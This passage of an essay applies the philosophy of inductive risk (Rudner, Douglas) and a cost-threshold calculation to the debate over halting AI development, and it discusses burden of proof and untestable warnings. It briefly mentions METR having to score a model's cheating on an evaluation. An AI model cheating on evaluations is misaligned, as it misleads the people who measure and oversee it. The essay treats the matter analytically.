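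In "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner explained why the required evidence varies. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

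Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this objection and replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Heather Douglas strengthened the reply in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), using studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which showed tumours, so somebody had to classify the doubtful slides before anyone could calculate a probability. METR faced a similar choice when it had to score a model's cheating as success or failure.

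Douglas also limited the role of values, arguing in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that the consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence we require but cannot replace evidence. The severity of extinction is therefore a reason to act on a smaller probability, but it is not evidence that extinction is more likely.

A simple calculation shows how the cost of each error sets the threshold. Let *P* be the probability of the danger, *L* the loss if it strikes, *s* the share of that loss a precaution would prevent, and *K* the precaution's cost. The precaution is worth taking if

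$$P > \frac{K}{sL}$$

Suppose a precaution would prevent half of a loss that is 20 times the precaution's cost. It is worth taking if the risk is above 10 per cent. The assessor with three hypotheses should therefore take it at the start, when the total risk is 20 per cent, and drop it after ten quiet years, when the risk is 9.7 per cent. If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, the threshold is 0.2 per cent, and she should keep the precaution for about 194 quiet years.

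The threshold also determines whether it makes sense to wait for a warning. Supporters of a halt to AI development acknowledge in *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* that many people are waiting for more evidence, partly because AI now does so much less harm than those supporters predict it will. Waiting protects people only if the danger gives warning signs and somebody responds to them. Yudkowsky and Soares complain in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* that AI companies have not meaningfully reacted to the signs they already have.

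The burden of proof can also fall on the wrong people. Columbia's managers required engineers to prove that the foam strike had made the orbiter unsafe, but the managers controlled access to the pictures that might have shown it. AI developers have a similar advantage over their critics because they control access to the models. It is reasonable to ask the side that can obtain the evidence to produce it, whichever claim it defends.

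### Warnings that only add precautions

Herley warned that unfalsifiable claims of danger can add precautions but never remove them. Inductive risk seems to make this worse, because anyone can lower the threshold for a precaution by imagining a larger loss, and a lower threshold means a longer wait for evidence that could lift the precaution. When that wait is 194 years, the claim of danger meets the moderate Bayesian standard in principle but not in practice.

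Rudner's argument gives some protection against untestable warnings because it counts the harm of wrongly accepting a warning as well as the harm of wrongly rejecting it. A halt to AI development would delay any medicines that AI might have helped to discover, and the deaths during that delay would count as a harm of the halt. Someone could also give an equally untestable warning against halting: "Without superintelligence, humanity will one day die in a disaster that it could have prevented." If both warnings threaten the same loss, people cannot choose between them by the size of the loss and have to compare the evidence for each.

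Many warnings can be tested together even when none can be refuted on its own. Suppose an agency has issued 100 independent warnings and gives each disaster a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year. It should expect about two disasters a year. If its estimates were right, the chance of no disasters in three years would be about 0.2 per cent, so if none happened, it should lower most of those estimates. This test works better for flood warnings or computer security than for extinction, where there are few separate warnings to count.

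For a single warning with very high stakes, the best protection is to extend Herley's proposal and state in advance the conditions for removing the precaution. According to S.K., the book calls for governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence until researchers have solved misalignment. A government that agreed would need to know which results would count as a solution. If no result could count, the ban would resemble Herley's password rules, which nobody could find grounds to drop.
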